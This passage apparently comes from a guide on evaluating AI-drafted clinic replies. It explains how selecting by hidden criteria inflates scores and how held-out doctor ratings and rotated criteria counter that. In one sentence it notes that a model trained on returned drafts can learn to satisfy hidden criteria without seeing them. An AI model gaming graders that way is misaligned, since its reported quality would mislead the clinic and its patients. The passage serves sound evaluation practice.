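The hidden criteria become a target as the clinic keeps using them. Even a single choice of the draft with the highest hidden score favours drafts that chance has scored too high. If four accepted drafts are equally good and their hidden scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one criterion, the highest score will be about one criterion too high on average. The clinic can therefore use the hidden score to help choose a draft, but shouldn't report it as a measure of quality.

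Choosing between prompts during development adds more selection. Suppose the clinic tries 50 versions of its prompt, all equally good, and the average hidden score for each has a random error of 0.02. The highest-scoring version will appear to be 0.045 better than it is. Designers may also read the failures and tell the writer to put the main advice first, which effectively reveals a hidden criterion. If the clinic later trains a model on the returned drafts, the model can learn to satisfy the hidden criteria without seeing them.

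The clinic can slow this down by regularly moving some hidden criteria to the visible list and replacing them with new ones based on faults that doctors find in recent replies. It also needs doctors to rate a separate sample of replies. It should not use those ratings to choose drafts, prompts or stopping points, and if it does, it needs a new sample.
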